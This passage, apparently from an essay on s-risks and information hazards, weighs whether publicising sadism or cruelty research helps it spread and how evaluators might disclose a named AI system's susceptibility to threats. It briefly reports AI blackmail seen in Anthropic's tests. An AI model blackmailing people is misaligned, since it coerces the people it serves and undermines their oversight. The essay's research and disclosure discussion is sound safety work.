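In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler worries that researching sadism may draw attention to the values behind it and help them spread. Any agent creating vast suffering out of sadism seems very unlikely by default, so discussing the possibility could make it more likely rather than less. Buhler leaves the question open and suggests looking for historical evidence on whether sadism became more common as it became better known.

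*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues for more publicity. Leaders racing to build AI might slow down if they thought their own children could suffer under it, and thinking about suffering could help turn vague moral ideas into exact instructions for engineers. Both this argument and Buhler's worry are plausible, but neither comes with evidence about what publicity has done.

The worry seems less serious when the subject is instrumental reasons for inflicting suffering. Readers are unlikely to develop a taste for cruelty by learning that paying people usually works better than terrorizing them. AI systems that learn from text may be more easily influenced, since Kutasov and colleagues suspect that stories about badly behaved AIs contributed to the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. If they are right, vivid accounts of cruel machines could do harm that a table of incentives wouldn't. People who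 write rules for police systems or digital workers need to know an agent's incentives and what would change them, and an assessment can explain both without describing the suffering in detail.

Results about a particular AI system are riskier to publish. If an evaluator reported that a named system gives in to 30% of threats against digital minds, anyone who gains from making threats when more than 9% succeed would have reason to threaten that system. The evaluator could first report the figure privately to the developer, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Publishing a finding that the system never gives in would discourage threats, but if evaluators published only findings like this immediately, threateners would learn to treat a delay as a sign of weakness. Evaluators could avoid this by waiting equally long before publishing any result.
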